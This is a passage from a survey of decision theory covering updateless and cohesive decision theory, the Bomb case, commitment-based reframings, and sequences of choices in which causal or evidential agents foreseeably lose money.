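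Dai's original algorithm chose an output for one input at a time. In a 2010 follow-up, Dai changed it to choose the whole strategy at once. The 2009 post also leaves two large problems open: how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, such as claims about what Omega's prediction program will output, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

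### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham reached a similar theory in philosophy. A *comprehensive strategy* lists an act for every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of her beliefs and values at the time and the acts available. Cohesive decision theory scores each strategy S by

```
CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w)
```

Here w is a way the world could turn out, ic gives the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu gives her initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w given that she follows S. In the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if she followed S. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it lists for her present problem, which is in effect the act she would have bound herself to perform at the start.

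A cohesive agent can work out the best strategy for the first time when Omega asks for the money. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan, whereas a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense carries out a plan that she chose earlier.

The evidential and causal versions both recommend paying Omega if the coin is tossed after the agent comes into existence. Both also recommend eating vanilla in Newcomb's Soda, because following a strategy from the start neither causes nor indicates which soda a later random process will assign. If the prediction in Newcomb's problem was made before the agent existed, the evidential version recommends taking one box, because following a one-boxing strategy is still evidence that the box is full, while the causal version recommends taking both, because the strategy can't have caused the prediction. The evidential version may also recommend avoiding gum if people's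 strategies are correlated with their genes, since the gum gene is present from the start.

An agent has no obvious reason to act on beliefs she has since revised. Meacham answers that the strategy already accounts for what she has learned, because it can specify different acts for different beliefs. Anyone who objects that an act is unreasonable given her current beliefs is assuming that the standard theory is right about what is reasonable. Meacham thinks the case for a cohesive theory is as strong as our intuitions about its verdicts.

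Some verdicts are odd. A cohesive theory sends Meacham's alcoholic to the bar, even if she expects to give in and drink.

The choice of initial beliefs also matters. The first beliefs a person ever had seem an arbitrary place to start, so Meacham prefers what she ought to believe with no evidence. If her initial beliefs already settled what was in the transparent boxes, even an evidential agent who could bind herself would take both. An updateless agent has the same problem, and Demski thinks one of the main philosophical questions about UDT is what its starting beliefs are in real life, including which mathematical truths they should contain. Suppose that Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. An updateless agent whose starting beliefs include every digit has no reason to pay if the digit went against her, but one who starts by giving each outcome a 50% probability will pay.

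### Satan's Apple

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne drew a different lesson in 2004 from cases in which agents would gain by being bound. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half of the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at shorter and shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will lose her place in Eden, a loss of 10 units of utility.

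Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting one more gives her a little more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If she regards each choice as independent of the rest, causal and evidential reasoning both favor accepting. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the first hundred. No predictor is involved, and Eve can foresee the result from the start. The puzzle depends on there being infinitely many pieces, because if accepting the hundredth piece were what got her expelled from Eden, she would refuse it.

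Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not blame Eve's reasoning. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, CDT and EDT would permit her to do so. In a passage Meacham quotes, they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Their underlying idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Binding here is an extra option that leads straight to the outcome some plan would have produced. It is not willpower, because an agent who always follows CDT can't use willpower to carry out a plan that CDT rejects.

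The principle excuses evidential agents who take both transparent boxes, since they would bind themselves beforehand if they could. It also excuses some embarrassing behaviour by causal agents. In a story of Gibbard and Harper's, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until jackals come to eat him. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows surer that Death is there and turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. A causal agent can foresee that he will wander for four hours, tired and thirsty, and he would bind himself to go straight to one of the cities if he could.

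#### Meacham's case against the Binding Principle

Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone the option of binding herself puts her in a different decision problem. Even if Eve would be all right with that option, that doesn't make CDT's advice any better in the problem she actually faces.

Meacham compares this defence of causal agents to the claim that the man in the desert would be fine if he could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict. Such a coin would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%, so it changes the case completely. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks a decision theory only has to work for omniscient people.

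Cohesive decision theory lets Eve stop after a finite number of pieces without binding herself. The result is therefore avoidable, and a theory that leads to it can't be excused on the grounds that every theory would.

Schwarz has some sympathy with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, and has argued elsewhere that an ideally rational agent must be able to randomise. He also thinks that an agent who has bound herself no longer decides anything and carries out the plan like an automaton. On this view, a rational agent might end up taking one box but could never rationally *decide* to, so her behaviour is no evidence that one-boxing is the rational choice.

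### Predictors that reward the opposite plan

Schwarz also doubts that committing to one box in every Newcomb's Problem would leave you better off. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you are someone who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000, while those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. You can't say which disposition is better without knowing which demon you are more likely to meet.

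A commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas demons like Schwarz's are rare. Schwarz doubted that everyday cases show much about Newcomb's Problem, because real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another.

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the same problem for people who pay Omega. A being called No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega if they had never met No-mega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a plan to pay Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better plan only if p is below about 33%.

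This does not refute UDT or cohesive decision theory, because both choose the plan that is best by the agent's starting probabilities. But someone who pays Omega must think No-mega is less likely than Omega, while an agent who considers only what will happen after tails needs no such opinion.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's *Critique* contains the hardest test of these theories. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she predicted Right. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

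Causal and evidential agents take Right and lose $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left, there would be no bomb, and you would keep your $100. UDT also recommends Left if its utilities count every copy of you alike. Evidential cohesive decision theory recommends Left if your starting beliefs include the predictor's record but not her note. Causal cohesive decision theory recommends Right if she made her prediction before you existed.

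Judged in advance, the plan to take Left even on seeing a bomb carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, while the plan to take Right costs $100 almost every time. Most people accept far greater risks to save less. Even if the predictor made one mistake in a million, someone who would pay no more than $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death should still plan to take Left.

MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. Paying Omega violates this principle, and so does leaving behind $1,000 you can see. Anyone who accepts it has therefore rejected updateless choice before hearing about the bomb. The Bomb case mainly makes the loss larger, which may persuade people who would readily have given up $100.

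#### Replies on behalf of taking Left

Demski replies that the description starts too late, when the agent is already facing the bomb. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should score agents on everything that could happen to them from there. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that agents who take Left do better. Demski compares the objection that they burn to criticizing a good bet because the gambler happened to lose. The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't do anything about it, while an agent facing the bomb can still take Right.

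Dai pointed out that MacAskill does not say what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, you can infer from seeing a bomb that the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. If the simulation sees a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent might reason that the simulation will end whatever she chooses, so her choice matters to her only if she is real, and she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me".

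Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but did not know what to say to someone who answers that she made no such commitment and now wants to live. Dai thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have selfish values.

Others question the numbers. One commenter thought that anyone who saw the bomb should conclude that her information about the predictor was wrong, and take Right. But if she had initially thought the information was very probably correct, her best plan would still have been to take Left.

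*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT from August 2025, argues that critics overlook their own assumptions. If the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, the agent should choose as though she were also determining the prediction. This explains why Left is the best plan. MacAskill can accept that Left is the best plan and still deny that she should follow it once she can see the bomb.

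### Acts or commitments?

CDT and EDT assess acts, while MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which decision procedure is best to have. He proposes keeping CDT and applying it to everything. Defecting is then the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the right sort of person to be is often one who cooperates. *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, by Cole Wyeth, similarly treats the best actions, policies for choosing actions and agents as separate subjects.

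In July 2026, Elias Schmied proposed a version of this idea in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*. Schmied wrote that the debate over Bomb had reached an impasse, and that Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, had called FDT's recommendation "insane". Schmied suggests that people like Dai and Yudkowsky have really been doing *commitment theory*. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance when that leads to better results. You could therefore make one "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who made this commitment would pay Omega and take Left without having to call either choice rational.

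Several people who replied to Schmied doubted that they could keep such a commitment. One would give up a few hundred dollars to honor a past self's wishes, but would not burn to death. Another was quite sure they had committed to staying alive, even if that meant losing $100 or spending an afternoon cleaning. If so, this person's best plan was always to take Right, and the case creates no conflict.

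Yudkowsky objected that a causal agent who makes a grand commitment becomes "Son of CDT" rather than a follower of FDT, and still takes both boxes if the prediction came before the commitment. Schmied answered that nobody has yet predicted human beings well enough for this to matter. Another reader pointed out that a commitment made today covers only what you learn from now on. If Omega tossed its coin last week and you already knew the result when you made the commitment, you would have no reason to commit to paying.

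Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written on FDT, agreed that there are two questions. Easwaran thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act, that FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb's Problem shows the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. Dai did not want to give up the word "rational" so easily. Dai argued that if people must force their future selves to be irrational, they have abandoned the search for an account on which one should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied does not think the reframing works in the end either. The introduction to *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes Schmied's discussion, says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments.

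Demski argues against separating the two questions in a 2026 essay. He compares advising an agent who already has certain beliefs with designing an agent and putting it into a problem. A designer needs to know how the agent comes to face the choice, and can check whether its beliefs match what will happen to agents like it. On the definition Demski favours, this check rules out the smoking lesion problem for a causal agent, because the problem's statistics cannot be true of people who all decide as that agent does. The transparent-box problem passes the check, and agents who leave the $1,000 win more on average.

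Demski admits that UDT gives the best plan for each of these problems only if someone supplies the probabilities from before the evidence, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current state (and, for CDT, some causal information). In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied the related question of when an agent that maximises expected utility will keep its properties over time, and sketched some basic results for several versions of UDT.

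Demski's other argument concerns what makes something a single agent. An agent's many decisions normally serve a shared purpose, so good advice should not set them against each other. An evidential agent who would pay to stop her later self from taking both transparent boxes is in conflict with herself. But Demski does not think that every agent has to pay Omega. An agent who cares only about the world she is actually in learns what she cares about when she learns how the coin landed. If she then refuses to pay, she is not necessarily working against a shared purpose. Demski has not fully worked out this idea, which would make updateless choice depend partly on an agent's values.

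## 2008 to 2026: Sequences of choices that cost causal or evidential agents money

Most of the conflicts described so far have been between a single choice and a commitment that the agent wishes it had made. An agent that faces two choices in a row can lose money through such a conflict, as the player with the switch lost two pennies over the Allais gambles. Philosophers have built money-losing sequences for both CDT and EDT, and they disagree about whether the losses count against either theory.

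### Newcomb Insurance

The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem is that you should not choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of acts, and that causal agents violate the version for sequences. His example is Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz (2021) discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

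In this version the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor, who is almost never wrong, expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about the choice. If the agent bets that the prediction was accurate, he wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong. If he bets that it was mistaken, he wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

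| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets on an accurate prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets on a mistake | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bets on an accurate prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bets on a mistake | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent starts with the last choice. Whichever boxes he takes, he will be nearly sure that the predictor foresaw it, so he will bet on an accurate prediction. His choice of boxes is therefore between the first row and the third. If he is confident that the predictor expected one box, he compares $125 with $25 and takes one. If he is confident that the predictor expected two, he compares −$75 with $25 and takes both.

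Either way, a causal agent ends up with a dominated pair of acts, although dominance is his reason for taking both boxes in the original problem. Whatever the predictor expected, the first row is $50 worse than the fourth, and the third is $50 worse than the second.

The causal agent has not necessarily lost money. If he takes one box and bets that the prediction was accurate, he almost always leaves with $125, and an evidential agent would make the same choices. Someone who took both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong would probably lose $25. Ahmed's example therefore does more to weaken the argument for two-boxing than to show that causal agents lose money.

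### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Schwarz uses the example to define dynamic consistency. A plan is *rationally choosable* if an agent could rationally pick it in a single choice between all possible plans, sure that she would follow it. It is *rationally implementable* if, at each point, she could rationally choose what the plan specifies. Dynamic consistency means that a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. One might expect this of an agent whose basic desires stay the same, who updates by conditional probability, and who knows that she will choose rationally at every point.

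Newcomb Insurance seems to meet these conditions. Nothing relevant happens between the two choices. Yet if the agent could settle both at once, under CDT he should rule out betting on an accurate prediction, since both plans that include this bet are dominated. When he reaches the bet, under CDT he should make it.

The agent can only remain undecided among the four plans, because settling on any of them makes another look better. If he settles on taking one box, he becomes confident that the predictor expected it, and then the plan in the fourth row looks best. If he settles on the fourth-row plan, he becomes confident that the predictor expected two boxes, and then the plan in the second row looks best.

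Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives a clearer case by adding the option of tossing a coin to pick the boxes. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. The only choosable plan is now to toss the coin and bet that the prediction is wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If the agent makes the choices one at a time, he also has other stable options, meaning acts that still look best once he expects to perform them. Under the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, the agent picks the best stable option, so he takes one box and then bets that the prediction is accurate, for $125. This version fails the test in both directions, because the plan he could choose is not the one he could carry out. A more permissive version allows any stable option, so he can carry out the coin plan. Schwarz proves that under the permissive version, the agent can carry out every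 choosable plan in simple sequences without new information, apart from some bizarre cases.

The agent does better here if he cannot settle both choices at once. If he could, he would toss the coin, and the box would be full only half the time. A causal agent would pay to be bound in advance in Newcomb's Problem, but here he should not bind himself even if it were free.

Schwarz does not think failing the test is a fault, because an agent controls only what he does now and should treat his future acts like somebody else's. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the agent at the boxes may notice that it would be better to take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was wrong. But taking both boxes would not get him this result, because he would still go on to bet that the prediction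 was accurate. If he made the two choices at the same moment, he would control both, and different advice would be correct.

This reply fits the idea behind CDT, but it has the odd consequence that a minute's delay between two choices can change what the agent should do, even if he learns nothing in that minute. Evidential agents can also give this reply. An evidential agent who takes both transparent boxes, after wishing she could bind herself to take one, can say that she too controls only her present act.

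### A loss the causal agent can foresee

The causal agent in Newcomb Insurance usually makes a profit. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer on which he should expect to lose. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a box that he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. The expected value of buying is (0.25 × $3) − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidential agent buys neither box.

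A causal agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p0, p1 and p2 be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full if she expected nothing or the second, and the second is full if she expected nothing or the first. Adding the two probabilities gives

```
(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0 ≥ 1
```

So he must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He expects to gain at least (0.5 × $3) − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has bought it, he will agree that it is probably empty.

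Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. He could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats this as a fact about the future. Since he expects to lose $0.25 on the purchase, he pays the $0.20. An evidential agent who knew he would follow CDT by Tuesday would pay it too.

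Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent can excuse a change of mind by pointing to an event that explains it, such as the prediction in Newcomb's Problem or a look inside transparent boxes. But no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing new. Only his point of view changes, because Tuesday's choice is now in the present rather than the future.

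On Schwarz's view, this is the change that matters, and a buyer who can't control what he does on Tuesday is right to pay on Monday. The defence doesn't help with Tuesday's offer taken alone, where the buyer has a single choice and spends a dollar on something he knows he will soon value at 75 cents.

#### Ways out for the causal theorist

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she can tell which box a causal buyer will choose 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the other one, and he will still buy while she gains about a cent per sale on average. Most people are at least that predictable, and she could predict a computer program perfectly if she had its code. The buyer could toss a coin to choose his box, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing to buying whichever box looks better. The seller might watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes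 if she saw one.

Another response is to change CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, since buying nothing is better than paying to buy nothing. But he would still lose on the boxes if the seller had never made Monday's offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that such a theory can depend on trivial details. Suppose a predictor scans an agent's brain on Friday and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he first had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the policy he would have committed to then is to take one box. Without the peppermint, his first choice comes after the scan, and he takes both. (Cohesive decision theory avoids this by always going back to the agent's initial beliefs.)

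A third option is for the buyer to use several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. He could then judge each choice by the set that makes it look worst. He would buy nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Two-boxers can therefore avoid the loss, but only by giving up the ordinary formula for expected utility.

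The philosopher Dmitri Gallow described another certain loss in a comment under Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has foreseen which box he will end up with and left it empty, put $100 in the one after it, and put a demand for $100 in the third. If x is the probability that he keeps his first box, a causal agent values keeping it at 100x − 100 dollars and exchanging it at 100x − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more to him whatever x is, so he pays $60 and gets an empty box. An agent who keeps his first box also finds it empty but saves the $60. Schwarz found the case worrying, at least if the predictor can also foresee how an undecided agent ends up acting.

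### Regret that evidential agents can foresee

Evidential agents get into similar trouble when they expect to learn something. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the idea that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. The principle he derives from it, Desire Reflection, is

```
D1(X) = E1[ D2(X) ]
```

D1(X) is how desirable X is to her now, and the right-hand side is how desirable she expects it to be later. Arntzenius applies the principle only when her desires change because she gains evidence. He compares her later self to a friend who shares her beliefs and values but has extra information. If the friend could advise her but not pass on the information, she should take the advice.

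In his example, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Mary, an evidential agent, values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. She types her choice into a computer and will see what is in the boxes before anyone carries it out. By then she won't be certain what she typed. If she sees $10 in the opaque box, taking both will be worth $11 and taking one will be worth $10. If she sees that it is empty, taking both will be worth $1 and taking one will be worth nothing. She can therefore foresee that she will hope she chose both.

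The reason is that the two theories weight outcomes by different probabilities. If Mary updates properly, her present probability that the box is full must equal the average of the probabilities she might later have. CDT uses this unconditional probability, so a causal agent's present valuation of an option also equals the average of her possible later valuations. EDT uses the probability that the box is full *given* that she takes one box, which need not equal the average of its possible later values.

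*Desire Reflection*, a 2008 post on Schwarz's blog, argues that the principle is too strong. Suppose Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning through an administrative error. She should obviously buy one. Later, she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. Either way, not having bought one would be better by $1. She could foresee this from the start, but it was no reason not to buy.

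The two cases differ in that the ticket helps cause the win that Mary learns about, whereas taking one box doesn't help fill it. Arntzenius's proof that causal agents satisfy the principle also covers only evidence about how things stood before the act. He could limit the principle to such evidence, which would exclude the lottery, but an evidential theorist might reasonably ask why she should accept a limit that suits CDT so well.

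#### The baseball bets

Arntzenius also tried to show that evidential agents can end up poorer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Mary, an evidential agent, must place one of two bets on each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Given either prediction, she expects $1 more from the Red Sox bet, so she always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents per game on average. Arntzenius's causal agent always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

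As Schwarz reports, Ahmed replies that one should judge Mary's bet by the information she has when she places it. Among people who know they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true of people who know they will lose.

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, also finds that a causal agent who anticipates his own choice can't always bet on the Yankees. Suppose he hears that he will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. He must conclude that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT he should bet on them. But if he expects to bet on the Red Sox, he must conclude that the Yankees will win, so he should bet on the Yankees. Arntzenius assumes in his figures that the agent has no idea which bet he will place. If the causal and evidential agents could pay a small fee to avoid hearing the prediction, both would, and neither would end up richer than the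 other.

### Paying not to know

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the contents stay hidden, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it, so she pays the dollar. Wells points out that she would pay up to $799,000 to remain ignorant if the predictor were 90% accurate. This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding.

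Even after paying, she usually leaves much richer than a causal agent, who looks and takes both boxes. Wells therefore designed a game in which she ends up poorer and cannot blame the predictor. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless, but a light complicates matters. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and sets the light as follows:

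| | Predictor expected her to pay for the box | Predictor expected her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | On or off at random | On |
| Box holds the invoice | Off | On or off at random |

She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 not to look. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected it, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. She is therefore certain to gain $3,000 by paying. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is two in three, so her expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, her expected loss is about $3,667 if she pays for the box, and she is certain to lose $4,000 if she takes it for free. An evidential agent therefore pays $3,000 for the box whether the light is on or off.

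Before she looks, she can see where this will lead:

- look at the light, then pay for the box: an average loss of $2,000
- pay not to look, then take the box for free: an average loss of $1,000
- look at the light, then take the box for free: an average gain of $1,000

She would choose the third plan if she could, but she knows that she would not carry it out, so she follows the second. In Schwarz's terms, her best plan is choosable but not implementable. A causal agent follows the third plan because he never sees a reason to pay for the box, and he ends up $2,000 richer than she does however the coin lands. She is in a similar position to the causal buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid his own choice on Tuesday.

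#### Did the two agents have the same opportunities?

In Newcomb's Problem, a two-boxer can say that the predictor gave one-boxers better boxes. In Wells's case, the coin decides what is in the box, so both agents are equally likely to get the cheque. Wells concludes that the evidential agent is poorer because EDT recommends bad choices.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which this happens. In his view, the example could stand for any of four problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He adds a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents but do worse. As Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed objects that the two agents differ from the beginning. Each knows whether they will follow EDT or CDT at the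 second stage, so they have different evidence when they decide whether to look. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this spoils the comparison.

Weatherson is less sure that it does. The two agents also have different beliefs in the original Newcomb's Problem, where the evidential agent expects a full box and the causal agent expects an empty one. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their greater wealth either. It also seems reasonable to blame EDT for the fee, since the evidential agent expects to waste $3,000 only because she expects to follow EDT.

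One could say instead that the evidential agent loses because she can't bind herself. Wells answers that this can't explain why she does worse than the causal agent, since he can't bind himself either and he makes money.

### The Torture case

In all these examples, an evidential agent pays to stop herself from making a choice she now thinks is a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is less serious than their own case, Torture, in which the payment protects nothing.

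John's captors have tossed a fair coin in private. If it landed heads, they will free him, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, each light has a 90% chance of being red and is otherwise green. If it landed heads, these chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

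If this happens 200 times, with 100 heads and 100 tails, and John never pays, he will see about 20 red lights after heads and 180 after tails, so 90% of red lights mean torture. If he always pays, a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second. After heads, he sees red in both rounds 10 times and only in the second round 9 times, which makes 29 red lights. After tails, he sees red in both rounds 90 times and only in the second round 9 times, which makes 189. Then 189 of the 218 red lights, or about 86.7%, mean torture. Paying is therefore evidence against torture, so an evidential agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar prefers to pay.

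His captors still torture him 100 times in 200. His money buys only extra bad news, which makes each piece less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who pays her headache-prediction company to send false warnings along with its real ones. Causal agents and followers of FDT keep their dollar, because neither paying nor the decision procedure behind it affects the coin.

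The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. Some philosophers hold that when he sees a red light, he should conclude only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the chance of torture is the same whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. The 90% and 86.7% figures then hold on all the major views. Some readers may think that an agent who loses his memory can't be fully rational, so Isaacs and Levinstein also replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the evidence comes from what John actually chooses and not from any desire he could notice beforehand.

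John's choice also conflicts with his best plan. Before the first light, his chance of torture is 50% whatever he plans to do, so he would plan to keep his money. But this conflict does not explain why he pays. The agent in Optional Newcomb pays because of what she would otherwise do later, and she could use Schwarz's defence of the causal agent, that her later choice is out of her control. John can't use this defence, because no later choice depends on whether he pays. He mistakes a change in his evidence for a change in his prospects, and Lewis had accused EDT of the same mistake in 1981.

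### Does the richer agent have the better theory?

Weatherson has a further example, which avoids Ahmed's complaint about Wells. A player called Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The demon wants only to guess correctly, and before the game it predicted what Chooser would announce after each result. If the announcement tells it nothing about the coin, or surprises it, the demon guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are:

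| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, Chooser's average payoff depends on what the demon predicted for that case:

| After tails | Demon had predicted Up | Demon had predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Announces Up | 34 | 40 |
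| Announces Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential agent expects the demon to have predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, and the demon always guesses right. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Causal theorists disagree about this choice because neither announcement is better under every prediction the demon could have made. Weatherson sorts their views into four families, one of which gives the same answer as EDT here. On Gallow's theory, Chooser adds up each row and announces Up, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. She then also announces Up after heads, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random. Her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. Unlike the agents in Wells's game, the evidential agent and the follower of Gallow's theory have the same beliefs about what happens after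 heads, and they differ only in what they do after tails.

If the 400 is replaced with a smaller number, x, the follower of Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, which is less than the evidential agent's 42 whenever x is below 60. But x is a payoff after heads, when both agents make the same announcement. Their announcements differ after tails, when neither agent considers x. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot consistently use their winnings in Newcomb's Problem as an argument for EDT. He does not offer the game as an argument against EDT or for Gallow's theory, whose followers earn less in Newcomb's Problem.

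Schwarz goes further and thinks that arguments from riches always assume what they set out to prove. If he held a dinner at which causal theorists chose from a five-star menu and evidential theorists from rotten meat and stale bread, the causal theorists would eat better, but not because they chose better. A comparison is relevant only between people who face the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Ahmed requires that people have the same information, while Schwarz requires that everything outside their control be the same, including the contents of the boxes. Followers of FDT count people as facing the same choice even if one sees a full box and the other an empty one. Each standard favours its proponent's theory, and Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own.

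Weatherson's conclusion seems right for theories on which an agent considers only what can still happen. But the winnings in his game depend on how good each agent's whole plan was. Before the coin toss and the prediction, an evidential agent would rate always announcing Up at 127 and her actual plan at 42, so she would pay to be bound to always announce Up. If x is below 60, Gallow's follower is the one who departs from the best plan. An agent who picked the whole plan in advance, as updateless and cohesive theories recommend, would pick one plan when x is below 60 and the other when it is above, and would get the larger average for every value of x. Weatherson grants that his game does not stop defenders of such theories from citing their agents' winnings, but he rejects the theories for other reasons, particularly their advice in cases like Bomb, where a reliable predictor is known to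 have made a mistake.
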